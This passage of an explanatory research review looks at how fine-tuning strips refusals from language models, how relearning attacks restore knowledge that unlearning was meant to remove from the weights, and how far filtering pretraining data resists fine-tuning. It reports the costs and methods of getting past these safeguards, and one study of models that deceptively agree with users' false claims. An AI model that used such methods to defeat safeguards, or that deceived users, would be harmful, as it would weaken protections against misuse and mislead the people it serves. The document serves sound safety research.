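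A model that stops refusing answers more requests, but it hasn't learned anything new about the subject. The early studies tested whether the models had lost general knowledge or reasoning ability. GPT-4's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, went from 82.0% to 81.3% in Zhan's experiment. Llama 2-Chat 70B went from 62% to 63% in Lermen's. The average of six tests for Yang's version of Llama-2-13B-Chat went from 55.8 to 55.1.

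Those tests used questions that the models would have answered anyway. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) looks at accuracy on questions that a model had refused, including grade-school mathematics, where the right answers are known. Some ways of getting past a refusal made the answers much worse, but fine-tuning largely preserved the model's accuracy. (For attacks that use only prompts, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the loss shrinks in more capable Claude models.)

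Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for the attacks that produced the most harmful answers, the scores of some versions of Qwen3-8B on a harder version of MMLU fell from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may comply with every request but give answers of little use. The researchers therefore accepted only attacks that lowered this score by no more than a tenth. Under that limit, all 21 models in their main comparison still reached StrongREJECT scores above 0.74.

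Many earlier graders would have missed the difference. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the score, argues that they gave too much weight to whether a model agreed to answer and too little to the quality of its answer.

Suppose two models both refuse questions about dangerous viruses. One learned the biology in pretraining, while the other, like O'Brien's models, had it filtered out of its training data. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples might make both answer, but the second would give vague or wrong answers. Counting refusals would not distinguish them. The number of examples needed measures how weak the refusal is, not how much data it takes to teach a dangerous skill. A developer can measure the skill itself by testing a helpful-only version of the model, as OpenAI has done.

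### Whether harmful examples uncover behavior or add it

Harmful examples discourage refusals and also show the model how to give a harmful answer. Some of the resulting behavior might therefore be new, or might have been actually removed by safety training and then restored by the examples. If so, the example counts would partly measure how quickly a model learns a behavior.

Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 87.9% of requests after fine-tuning, compared with 68.6% for the base model on the same benchmark. This is some evidence that fine-tuning did more than undo the safety training, since that alone should not have pushed the rate above the base model's. However, the base model may have scored lower because base models are poor at following instructions, which the chat model had learned to do. A model with the same chat training but no safety training would be a fairer comparison.

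Yang and colleagues also found that their fine-tuned version of Llama-2-13B-Chat produced about 30 times as much toxic language about social groups as the original. They compared it only with the chat model, so it's unclear how much the base model would have produced.

It also takes far fewer harmful examples than harmless ones to undo safety training. When Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, it complied with 69% to 75% of harmful requests. In Cao's tests, training the same model on 1,600 general instructions led it to comply with 34% to 84%. Harmful examples may work faster because they directly contradict the model's refusals, while ordinary instructions only encourage helpfulness in general.

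Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals even though it gives the model no harmful behavior to copy. Harmful examples also affect answers well beyond what the examples cover. Yang's 200 test questions came from three categories of harm absent from the training data. The training was entirely in English, yet Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from about 19% to 98.5% in Chinese and 92.5% in French. Tian and colleagues found that harmful examples from outside programming undid refusals to write malicious code. A few dozen or a few hundred examples could not have supplied the content of all these answers, so most of it must have come from what the model already knew.

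Fine-tuning on a few examples does not remove every refusal. Zhan's version of GPT-4 initially refused 6 of 16 requests chosen to be more complex and potentially more dangerous than the rest. If the fine-tuning had switched off a single refusal mechanism, the model should have answered these too. It seems more likely that the examples both weaken the refusals and teach a general readiness to comply, which is strongest for requests like those in the training data. This readiness may be new behavior, but it relies on knowledge the model already had. The distinction between the two effects matters little to someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, because a malicious user gets the same answers either way.

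## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone

If a few dozen examples can remove a model's refusals, a developer may prefer to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Repeating pretraining on filtered data is expensive, so unlearning methods start from the finished model. These methods usually lower the model's scores on the unwanted subject, but the knowledge could be either gone or just harder to reach.

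### How unlearning methods work

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep. In gradient ascent with a retain term, training minimizes

−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set).

This makes the forget set harder for the model to predict while keeping the retain set easy. A larger α protects other knowledge better but weakens the forgetting.

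The loss on a forgotten answer has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it long after the model has stopped giving the answer. An answer with a probability of 1/1,024 has a loss of 10 bits, and one with a probability of about one in a million has a loss of 20. According to *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026), this unlimited loss is why gradient ascent damages a model's other abilities. The paper's own method stops raising the loss on a token once the model's prediction there is uncertain enough. Negative preference optimization (NPO), an older alternative, makes smaller and smaller updates as the answer's probability falls below its original value.

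Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal activity instead of its answers. If h is the list of numbers that describes this activity at one layer, RMU minimizes

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²,

where u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and h₀ is the original model's activity. On forget-set text, later layers then receive something close to noise. On retain-set text, they receive roughly what they did before. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, who study methods of this kind, adjust weights in only three layers to save memory, so all the other layers keep the weights they had.

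Developers can also train a model on wrong answers. Suppose the model has learned that Aidan Li, an invented person, was born in 1965, and a multiple-choice question also offers 1958, 1961 and 1994. The training data then include a sentence for each wrong year.

All these methods train the model to respond differently, but none of them tests whether the weights still contain the answer. A model can therefore do well on the training objective by no longer using knowledge it still stores.

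Some forgotten knowledge comes back without any further training. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) identified the words in each question that had mattered most to the original model's correct answer, then added an instruction to focus on those words. This recovered an average of 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books across six unlearning methods. They tried different combinations of words for each question, so a few of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses.

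*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also found that low accuracy on direct questions doesn't show that knowledge is gone. Questions that require several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones, but for models unlearned with NPO, two of the three recovery methods did slightly better on direct questions.

### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger (2024) set a stricter standard in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They use the example of the World Health Organization, which was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead and the training data had said so. If unlearning had fully removed the date, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two years the model had originally learned. The weights might still differ because training involves chance, but the differences wouldn't depend on the year.

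Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If both years were equally likely beforehand, the answer carries 1 bit. Someone who could work out the right year from the weights 90% of the time would show that they still held at least 0.53 bits. Someone who did no better than guessing would not show that they held none, because a better method might succeed.

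The definition works only for facts that are practically impossible to guess. For example, anyone with basic knowledge of history can infer that the World Health Organization did not exist in the Stone Age, and no unlearning method could be expected to prevent that inference.

### Training on some facts and testing others

To estimate how much information remains, Deeb and Roger randomly split a list of independent facts into a training group and a held-out group. They make the model unlearn both groups, fine-tune it on the training group, and test it on the held-out group.

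An ordinary relearning test is harder to interpret. Suppose a model regains its accuracy after 50 steps of training on forgotten facts. Unless the tester knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need, they can't tell whether the training uncovered the facts or taught them again.

Holding some facts back for the test avoids this problem. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help a model work out that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, so if it gets the second date right after training on the first, it must have known that date all along. Training on some facts can uncover the others because the developer suppressed them all in the same way, and undoing the suppression for some tends to undo it for the rest. The tester can also train on hundreds of facts without revealing the held-out answers.

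All of this depends on the facts being independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger took a set of invented birthdays that a model had never seen, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score across many settings was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. A gap this small is unsurprising when the best of many results is chosen.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts. One set came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice benchmark that researchers use as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

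| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | General knowledge, grouped into subjects with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning |

The researchers made the WMDP questions independent by dropping those that tested skills or resembled other questions. This left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity.

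In each run they trained on 628 facts and held out 157. They had the model unlearn the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested it with multiple-choice questions, so an unlearning method could not pass by suppressing the facts in only one format. They retrained for up to six passes through the data, tried six learning rates, and kept the best result. They recovered the most knowledge by training on the question, the answer's letter and its full text, rather than on the letter alone.

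### How much came back

The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on those facts after retraining).

Suppose retraining raises the unlearned model's score from 30% to 63%, and the original model scores 70% after retraining. The recovery rate is 63 ÷ 70, or 90%. The original is retrained too because some of the improvement may come from practice with the format.

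A model that had lost every fact would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, so its recovery rate in this example would be 25 ÷ 70, or 36%, instead of zero. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives 38 ÷ 45, or 84%, which is a better estimate of how much knowledge came back.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Among models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other questions, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% with every method. Most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights, even after correcting for guessing.

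Even when the researchers strengthened the unlearning method RMU until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining still brought back the forgotten dates. The need to protect other knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain why the unlearning methods failed.

The test could miss knowledge if a model hid each fact separately, since recovering some facts would then not help recover the rest. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the forgotten facts. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%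 after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining. The test thus worked in a fairly difficult case, although the researchers expect that it could fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network.

### Facts planted by fine-tuning

For the invented birthdays in the main experiment, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so very little of the knowledge came back. After RMU, the rate was still high.

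Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had stored the birthdays superficially, which made them easy to erase. That would fit Jain's finding that fine-tuning often adds only a thin wrapper to a model. Pretraining may store a fact more firmly because the fact appears in many documents and wordings.

The test used only one dataset, and the result depended on its details. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining did recover the information. The result changed when the researchers removed the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them.

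The difference between planted and pretrained facts matters because some popular unlearning benchmarks use planted ones. TOFU, for example, consists of questions about 200 invented authors. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how sensitive a model's predictions were to each weight before and after unlearning. On TOFU, most methods barely changed these sensitivities in Llama and Zephyr models. The methods may still have worked, since undoing a little fine-tuning may require only a small change. But a method that succeeds on TOFU could fail on dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

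### Which data bring knowledge back

Very little text can restore unlearned knowledge if it comes from the forget set. Dang and colleagues used a method similar to RMU to lower a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 63.9% to 26.8%. Fine-tuning on five samples from the forget set, which consists of biology papers, raised the score to 59.0%. The samples had at most 1,024 tokens each, or about 5,000 in all, which is too little to teach the answers to most of the 1,273 questions. By contrast, O'Brien's filtered models did not catch up after 305 million tokens.

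Training on text about the same subject doesn't always restore unlearned knowledge, however. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared data about the forgotten topic with data that shared only the sentence structure of the forgotten questions. In models that had unlearned TOFU facts through 50 steps of gradient ascent, the topic data recovered nothing even after many training steps, while the data with similar sentence structure restored forgotten keywords after a few. These facts were about invented people and were taught to the models for the experiment, so the result may not hold for knowledge learned in pretraining.

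*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that training on the forgotten examples was the strongest attack, recovering far more knowledge than training on indirect substitutes. With enough passes through the data, models recovered the knowledge regardless of the unlearning method used. But training on the forgotten examples would eventually teach them to any model, so recovery after many passes is weak evidence that the model had retained the knowledge.

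Developers can also try to unlearn a behavior. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied models that agreed with a user's false claim when told to please the user, but usually answered correctly when asked neutrally. They trained the models to give their neutral answers in both situations. This lowered the rate of false answers from 71.1% to 1.1% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights.

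Further training on 100 of the model's own honest answers left the rate at 2.2%. Training on ten deceptive answers to questions not used for unlearning raised it to 78.8%. Some of this increase was probably new learning, because the same ten examples made the original model give false answers to 44% of the questions on which it had previously resisted doing so. Unlike an independent fact, a behavior can spread from one question to another, so holding some questions back doesn't fully separate uncovering a behavior from teaching it.

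The number of examples needed also depended on how the researchers stored the change. When it was in separate LoRA weights, ten examples from the forget set raised the rate of false answers to 65.2%. The researchers then merged these weights into the model, as a developer would before releasing it, and attacked the merged version. Ten examples now raised the rate to only 2.2% in one run and 3.3% in another, so a tester who stopped there would have thought the unlearning was robust, but 25 examples raised it to 88.3%.

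Training on unrelated data can also bring unlearned knowledge back, but this seems to depend on the unlearning method. Training on general encyclopedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking in O'Brien's models. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed with a newer method, JensUn++, did not return when training continued on harmless data that the model was meant to retain. A developer therefore has to test each method for this effect.

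### Models that resist because they are broken

A model may also fail to relearn because it has lost most of its general abilities. Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to see how much of their accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions would return. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points, and a version made with a variant of RMU regained 30. Three others, including two made with gradient ascent, regained at most 1.2 points.

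Unlearning had badly damaged those three models, though they might look like the most successful. Their perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts what comes next, had risen roughly 100 to 1,000 times, and their scores on general questions had dropped sharply. One of the three had been trained using gradient ascent with a retain term. When Deeb and Roger tuned that method to keep 95% of the model's other accuracy, the forgotten knowledge came back.

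Three more versions regained almost nothing because, after unlearning, they still answered the dangerous questions about as well as the original model. A small gain after retraining is evidence that the knowledge was removed only if unlearning had lowered the model's score on that subject and preserved its other abilities.

Even the more selective methods can lower accuracy on neighboring subjects. The RMU version lost 48% of its original accuracy on the dangerous questions, but also 28% on subjects such as virology and computer security.

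### Newer methods that narrow the gap

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy. They split a model's internal activity on the forget set into directions, ranked by how much the activity varied along each. A few directions, shared by many different texts, accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activity along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change.

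According to their simplified theory, the share of the change along direction k that an attacker reverses in T steps is approximately

1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If ten steps reverse 90% of the change along a dominant direction, they reverse only about 2.3% along one with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore designed minor component unlearning (MCU), which leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. It works best together with an earlier technique, CIR, that removes dominant directions from each adjustment of the weights.

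They repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B. These are the results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with MMLU as a check on general knowledge. MLP breaking is another method that disrupts internal activity.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% (no unlearning) | Not reported | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
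| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Retraining restored 90% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 18% of the accuracy that the best combination had removed. On the biology questions, the same combination ended at 26.4%, barely above guessing. Its MMLU score shows the model was not broken. With MLP breaking, CIR had the larger effect, lowering the score after retraining from 55.8% to 37.2%, and MCU lowered it further to 31.6%. With RMU, MCU had the larger effect. CIR lowered the score from 54.6% to 50.5%, and MCU then lowered it to 43.3%. Without CIR, MCU lowered the RMU model's score after retraining by less than one point.

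Xiao and colleagues and *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) both summarize robustness as the difference between the scores before and after retraining. This can favor a method that removed less knowledge in the first place. In the table, RMU with CIR and MCU has a smaller difference than MLP breaking with CIR (11.6 points against 17.0), yet it leaves the model with more dangerous knowledge after retraining. The score after retraining matters more to anyone worried about misuse.

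These results show that unlearning can make knowledge much harder to recover by fine-tuning, but not that the knowledge is gone. The theory mostly predicts slower recovery, and a different attack might work better. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned one unlearned model on five forgotten samples, its biology score fell from 29.7% to 25.3%. The score rose to 62.8% when they instead compared the model's internal activity with the original model's and removed the direction in which unlearning had shifted that activity. Removing a direction can't supply the answers to the test's 1,273 questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's MMLU score by more than seven points, so poorly chosen settings may explain why the fine-tuning failed.

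### What evidence an unlearning claim needs

Deeb and Roger ask researchers to state whether their method is meant to remove information or make it harder to access. Researchers can also usefully distinguish both aims from the weaker claim that a model's outputs have changed.

To show that outputs have changed, a developer needs scores on the forgotten subject and on other subjects, before and after unlearning. The questions should vary in wording and format, and some should take several steps to answer. These tests may be enough when the aim is to keep a chatbot from revealing private information by accident, but they are not enough for an open-weight model.

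A developer who claims that unlearned knowledge has become hard to recover should state how much training data it takes to recover it. For Tang and Khanna's merged model, that would be more than ten examples from the forget set and at most 25. The developer also needs to report the kind of data, the number of passes and the computing power, and to try attacks other than fine-tuning. They also need general test scores to rule out a broken model. The most informative comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge, such as one trained on filtered data. If the unlearned model needs far less data than that model to reach the same score, much of the knowledge was probably still there.

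Showing that knowledge has been removed requires the strongest evidence. The facts should come from pretraining and be independent of one another, and accuracy on the held-out facts should stay close to guessing after the best attack anyone can find. The unlearned model should also do no better under that attack than a model that never learned the facts. A better attack might still recover something, so this evidence can make removal likely but can't prove it. The best result from Xiao and colleagues, on biology, comes close to this standard for the attack in the table.

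The held-out-facts test doesn't work for skills. Programming, for example, can't be split into independent parts, because practicing one part improves the others. A developer who claims to have removed a skill would have to show that the model needs about as much training to regain it as a comparable model needs to learn it for the first time.

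## Teaching a model what it never learned

A model needs far more data to learn a body of facts for the first time than to recover it, because it has to learn each fact separately and usually has to see each one many times.

### How many times a model has to see a fact

To measure how many times a model must see a fact to learn it, researchers insert invented facts, which it can't have seen elsewhere, into its training text a known number of times. Each appearance is one exposure. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million weights answered multiple-choice questions about such facts. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and leveled off at around 1,000. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports somewhat lower numbers. Its models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer in natural text, and most of the improvement in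 recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

The reason seems to be that the model forgets part of what each exposure teaches it. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), each exposure slightly raises the probability the model assigns to a fact, and the gain then fades, quickly at first and more slowly later. A fact that comes up rarely may lose most of each gain before the next exposure.

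These counts are averages, and some facts take far fewer exposures. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a model with a billion weights learned some facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times in its pretraining text, and forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times. However, the paper used a lenient test, counting a fact as learned if the model correctly answered at least one question about it.

Fine-tuning can teach a fact in fewer exposures than pretraining, perhaps because the same facts repeat with little other text in between. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, a model trained for 20 passes on 800 pairs of medical terms and catalog identifiers. It took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a pair if the weights already held some trace of it, and 11.4 if they didn't. After 20 passes, it still got 28% of the pairs wrong.

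Repeating the same sentence is also less useful than restating the fact in different ways. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared the two approaches in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Models trained on repeated statements often gave answers that were only roughly right, so their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading. They did worse than models trained on varied examples on questions that required applying a fact or combining it with others.

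Suppose it takes 20 tokens to state a fact and 100 exposures to learn it. Each fact then requires 2,000 tokens of training data, and 10,000 facts require 20 million. This is much more than in the earlier coupon-collecting example, where the model learned a fact the first time it saw it.

### How much knowledge fits in the weights

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured how many facts a model can store. They trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with six random attributes, such as a birth date and an employer. Because the attributes were random, they could calculate how much information a model must have stored to recall them.

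The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact depends on the surrounding data as well as on the fact, because other text can greatly reduce how much the model retains. When seven eighths of the training tokens were "junk", the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures per fact as they did without the junk. The reduction was threefold after 300 exposures and only 1.3-fold after 1,000. With a special token in front of every useful passage, the reduction at 100 exposures was only twofold.

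A model's storage capacity is unlikely to stop someone from teaching it a dangerous subject. Even if each of the 1,273 questions in WMDP's biology test took 1,000 bits of background knowledge to answer, the total would be about 1.3 million bits. That is about 0.01% of what a model with 6.9 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter. The harder part is finding enough text and training on it for long enough.

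### What pretraining is worth in task data

A skill can build on much of what a model already knows, unlike a separate fact. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured this benefit for Python programming in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained some models only on Python, and others first on English text and then on Python. They measured how much more Python the Python-only models would need to predict Python code as well as the others.

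They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β,

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
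| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million weights, pretrained on English text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, N^β is about 774 and (D_F)^α is about 9.7. This makes D_T about 142 million characters, so pretraining was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model was fine-tuned on. The curves that Hernandez and colleagues measured give a factor of about 1,000 for the same case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two.

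The published constants agree with the paper's extrapolation. For a GPT-3-sized model (175 billion weights) and a single character of Python, the constants give 356 million characters, and the paper gives 370 million. Rounding in the constants can explain the difference.

Because α is small, more fine-tuning data adds little to the benefit of pretraining. Increasing it from 300,000 to 3 million characters raises D_T only to about 215 million, and the multiple falls from 475 to 72. Making the model ten times larger increases D_T 2.4-fold, about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data (2.3-fold).

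The English text might have contained some Python, which would make transfer look stronger than it was. To check, Hernandez and colleagues made 0.3% of the pretraining data Python, about the amount needed to explain the result. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5-fold, so most of the original benefit must have come from English.

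The law holds only when fine-tuning data is scarce, which the researchers define as at most 10% of the data a model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. With much more data, small pretrained models did worse at Python than models trained only on Python. The researchers called this ossification and suggested that the pretrained weights had become hard to change. They tested only Python and left open whether the law holds for other subjects.

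*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines a "transfer gap", which describes the most that pretraining could contribute to a task, even with unlimited pretraining data. Where pretraining leaves much of the task unlearned, a developer has to collect examples of the task itself. If the task is to learn arbitrary facts that appear nowhere in the pretraining data, pretraining would teach the model little more than the language in which they are written.

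### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

Teaching a model new facts takes a lot of training data, so developers can use this as a safeguard by making sure a model never learns the dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering dual-use biology out of the 550 billion tokens used to train their 6.9-billion-parameter models.

The filter had two stages. For the first, a language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subjects, and 6,178 terms remained after a second check. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. The rest went to the second stage, a small language model trained on 198,184 labeled documents to recognize the unwanted material. This classifier removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it removed many documents that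 were probably harmless.

The word list alone caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier reduced these false alarms. Preparing both stages and running them on all the data took 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

The researchers trained each model in two phases, a long one on web text and a shorter one with more scientific and instructional material. They tried each combination of filters in the two phases and trained every model on the same number of tokens. They then tested the models on biology in two ways, once with the answer options shown and once with each answer scored separately. Guessing gives 25% on both tests.

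| Filter in first phase | Filter in final phase | Biology, options shown | Biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
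| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering removed most of the measurable biology knowledge with little or no loss of other abilities. The model in the third row did as well as the unfiltered one on MMLU and better on average. The higher average came mostly from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. Using only the word list in both phases lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points.

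### Checking that a low score means ignorance

The biology questions came from WMDP, and many of them are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger models scored 50% to 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them only the answer options.

The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way, leaving 868. For the second test, they showed the model no options and compared the probabilities it assigned to each answer. They excluded questions that make sense only with the options shown, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, leaving 1,076.

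Without these precautions, the test would have overstated both how much the filtered model knew and how much the filter had removed. The model filtered with only the word list scored 39.9% on the original test, with 49.1% on the questions that were easy to guess and 34.7% on the rest. On the test without options, it did no better than chance. The difference between this model and the unfiltered one was 13 points on the original test and 8.5 on the stricter questions.

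### Why 305 million tokens were not enough

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 steps. The models kept much of their resistance in all four attempts, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

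The number of exposures may help explain this. Fine-tuning used 24,453 papers and went through each passage only twice, so a fact that appeared in just one paper would have had two exposures. *What the Loss Curve Misses* found that models rarely learn a fact even after about eight. Only facts that many papers repeat would have had enough exposures. O'Brien and colleagues did not count how often each fact appeared, so this is a guess. If it is right, a smaller set of varied restatements might teach the tested facts with fewer tokens.

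One attack, which directly altered the models' internal activity, did better than fine-tuning. It raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the questions without answer options. The researchers suspect it taught the models a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions rather than any biology.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. All four attempts together took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 and consider it enough to reverse the filter. O'Brien and colleagues interpret their results as continued resistance, so the full cost might be higher, but most organizations and many individuals could afford even ten times as much.

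The data may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and that collecting truly dangerous material would take even more expertise. But they concede that nobody knows how good such a dataset has to be. A filter therefore protects best against people who have neither the right documents nor the knowledge to choose them.

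### Predicting medical text without knowing medicine

Several studies from 2026 have repeated the experiment with smaller models and other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine while trying to preserve biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens in them. Hiding tokens did less damage to biology for the same reduction in medical ability.

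They expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown in training. For their largest models, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the computing power to match the medical loss of a document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth to match that of a token-filtered model. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues report that another 2026 study, by Roland and colleagues, found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion weights.

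Filtered models were also harder to retrain than models treated with the unlearning method RMU, especially when the filtering was by token rather than by document. To match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, while the document-filtered one needed 1.5 times as many.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found even less resistance. Its document-filtered model, with about a billion weights, matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised the number of tokens needed to only 150,000. A filtered model that was also trained against medical text during pretraining needed 2.09 million. By this measure, document filtering was about 3,000 times weaker than O'Brien's results suggest.

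Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. If a paper has 5,000 tokens, 100,000 tokens is about 20 papers, too few to teach a model medicine. But they can teach it how medical papers are usually written and which terms tend to appear together, which makes nearly every sentence easier to predict. Each fact affects only a few tokens, so average loss can recover while the model still lacks most of the facts. *What the Loss Curve Misses* notes a similar problem in pretraining, where the text used to measure loss contained none of the rare facts the researchers inserted.

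The unfiltered models in these studies were also small. Glarou and Jaggi trained theirs on about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20 billion tokens in all, so it may not have known much medicine. O'Brien's models had 27 times as much training data and were tested on questions about particular facts. That kind of test is more relevant for judging whether a filter keeps dangerous facts out of a model, although loss is a useful warning that part of the ability may return quickly.

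The results for protein models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights to predict protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at viral proteins and had almost no effect on their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. The models recovered both in average loss and on a practical task, predicting the effects of mutations.

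One possible reason is that related proteins, unlike separate facts, share patterns, so learning about some of them helps a model predict others. Recovery did take more computation in larger models, rising from less than 0.04 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for models with up to 35 million weights to between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ for the one with 3 billion.

### Whether filtering works in larger models

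All of these 2026 experiments used smaller models than O'Brien's, so they can't show whether filtering still works in the largest open-weight models. The best evidence at larger scale comes from OpenAI, which found the filtering in its gpt-oss models ineffective but published little detail about it, so the result is hard to interpret.

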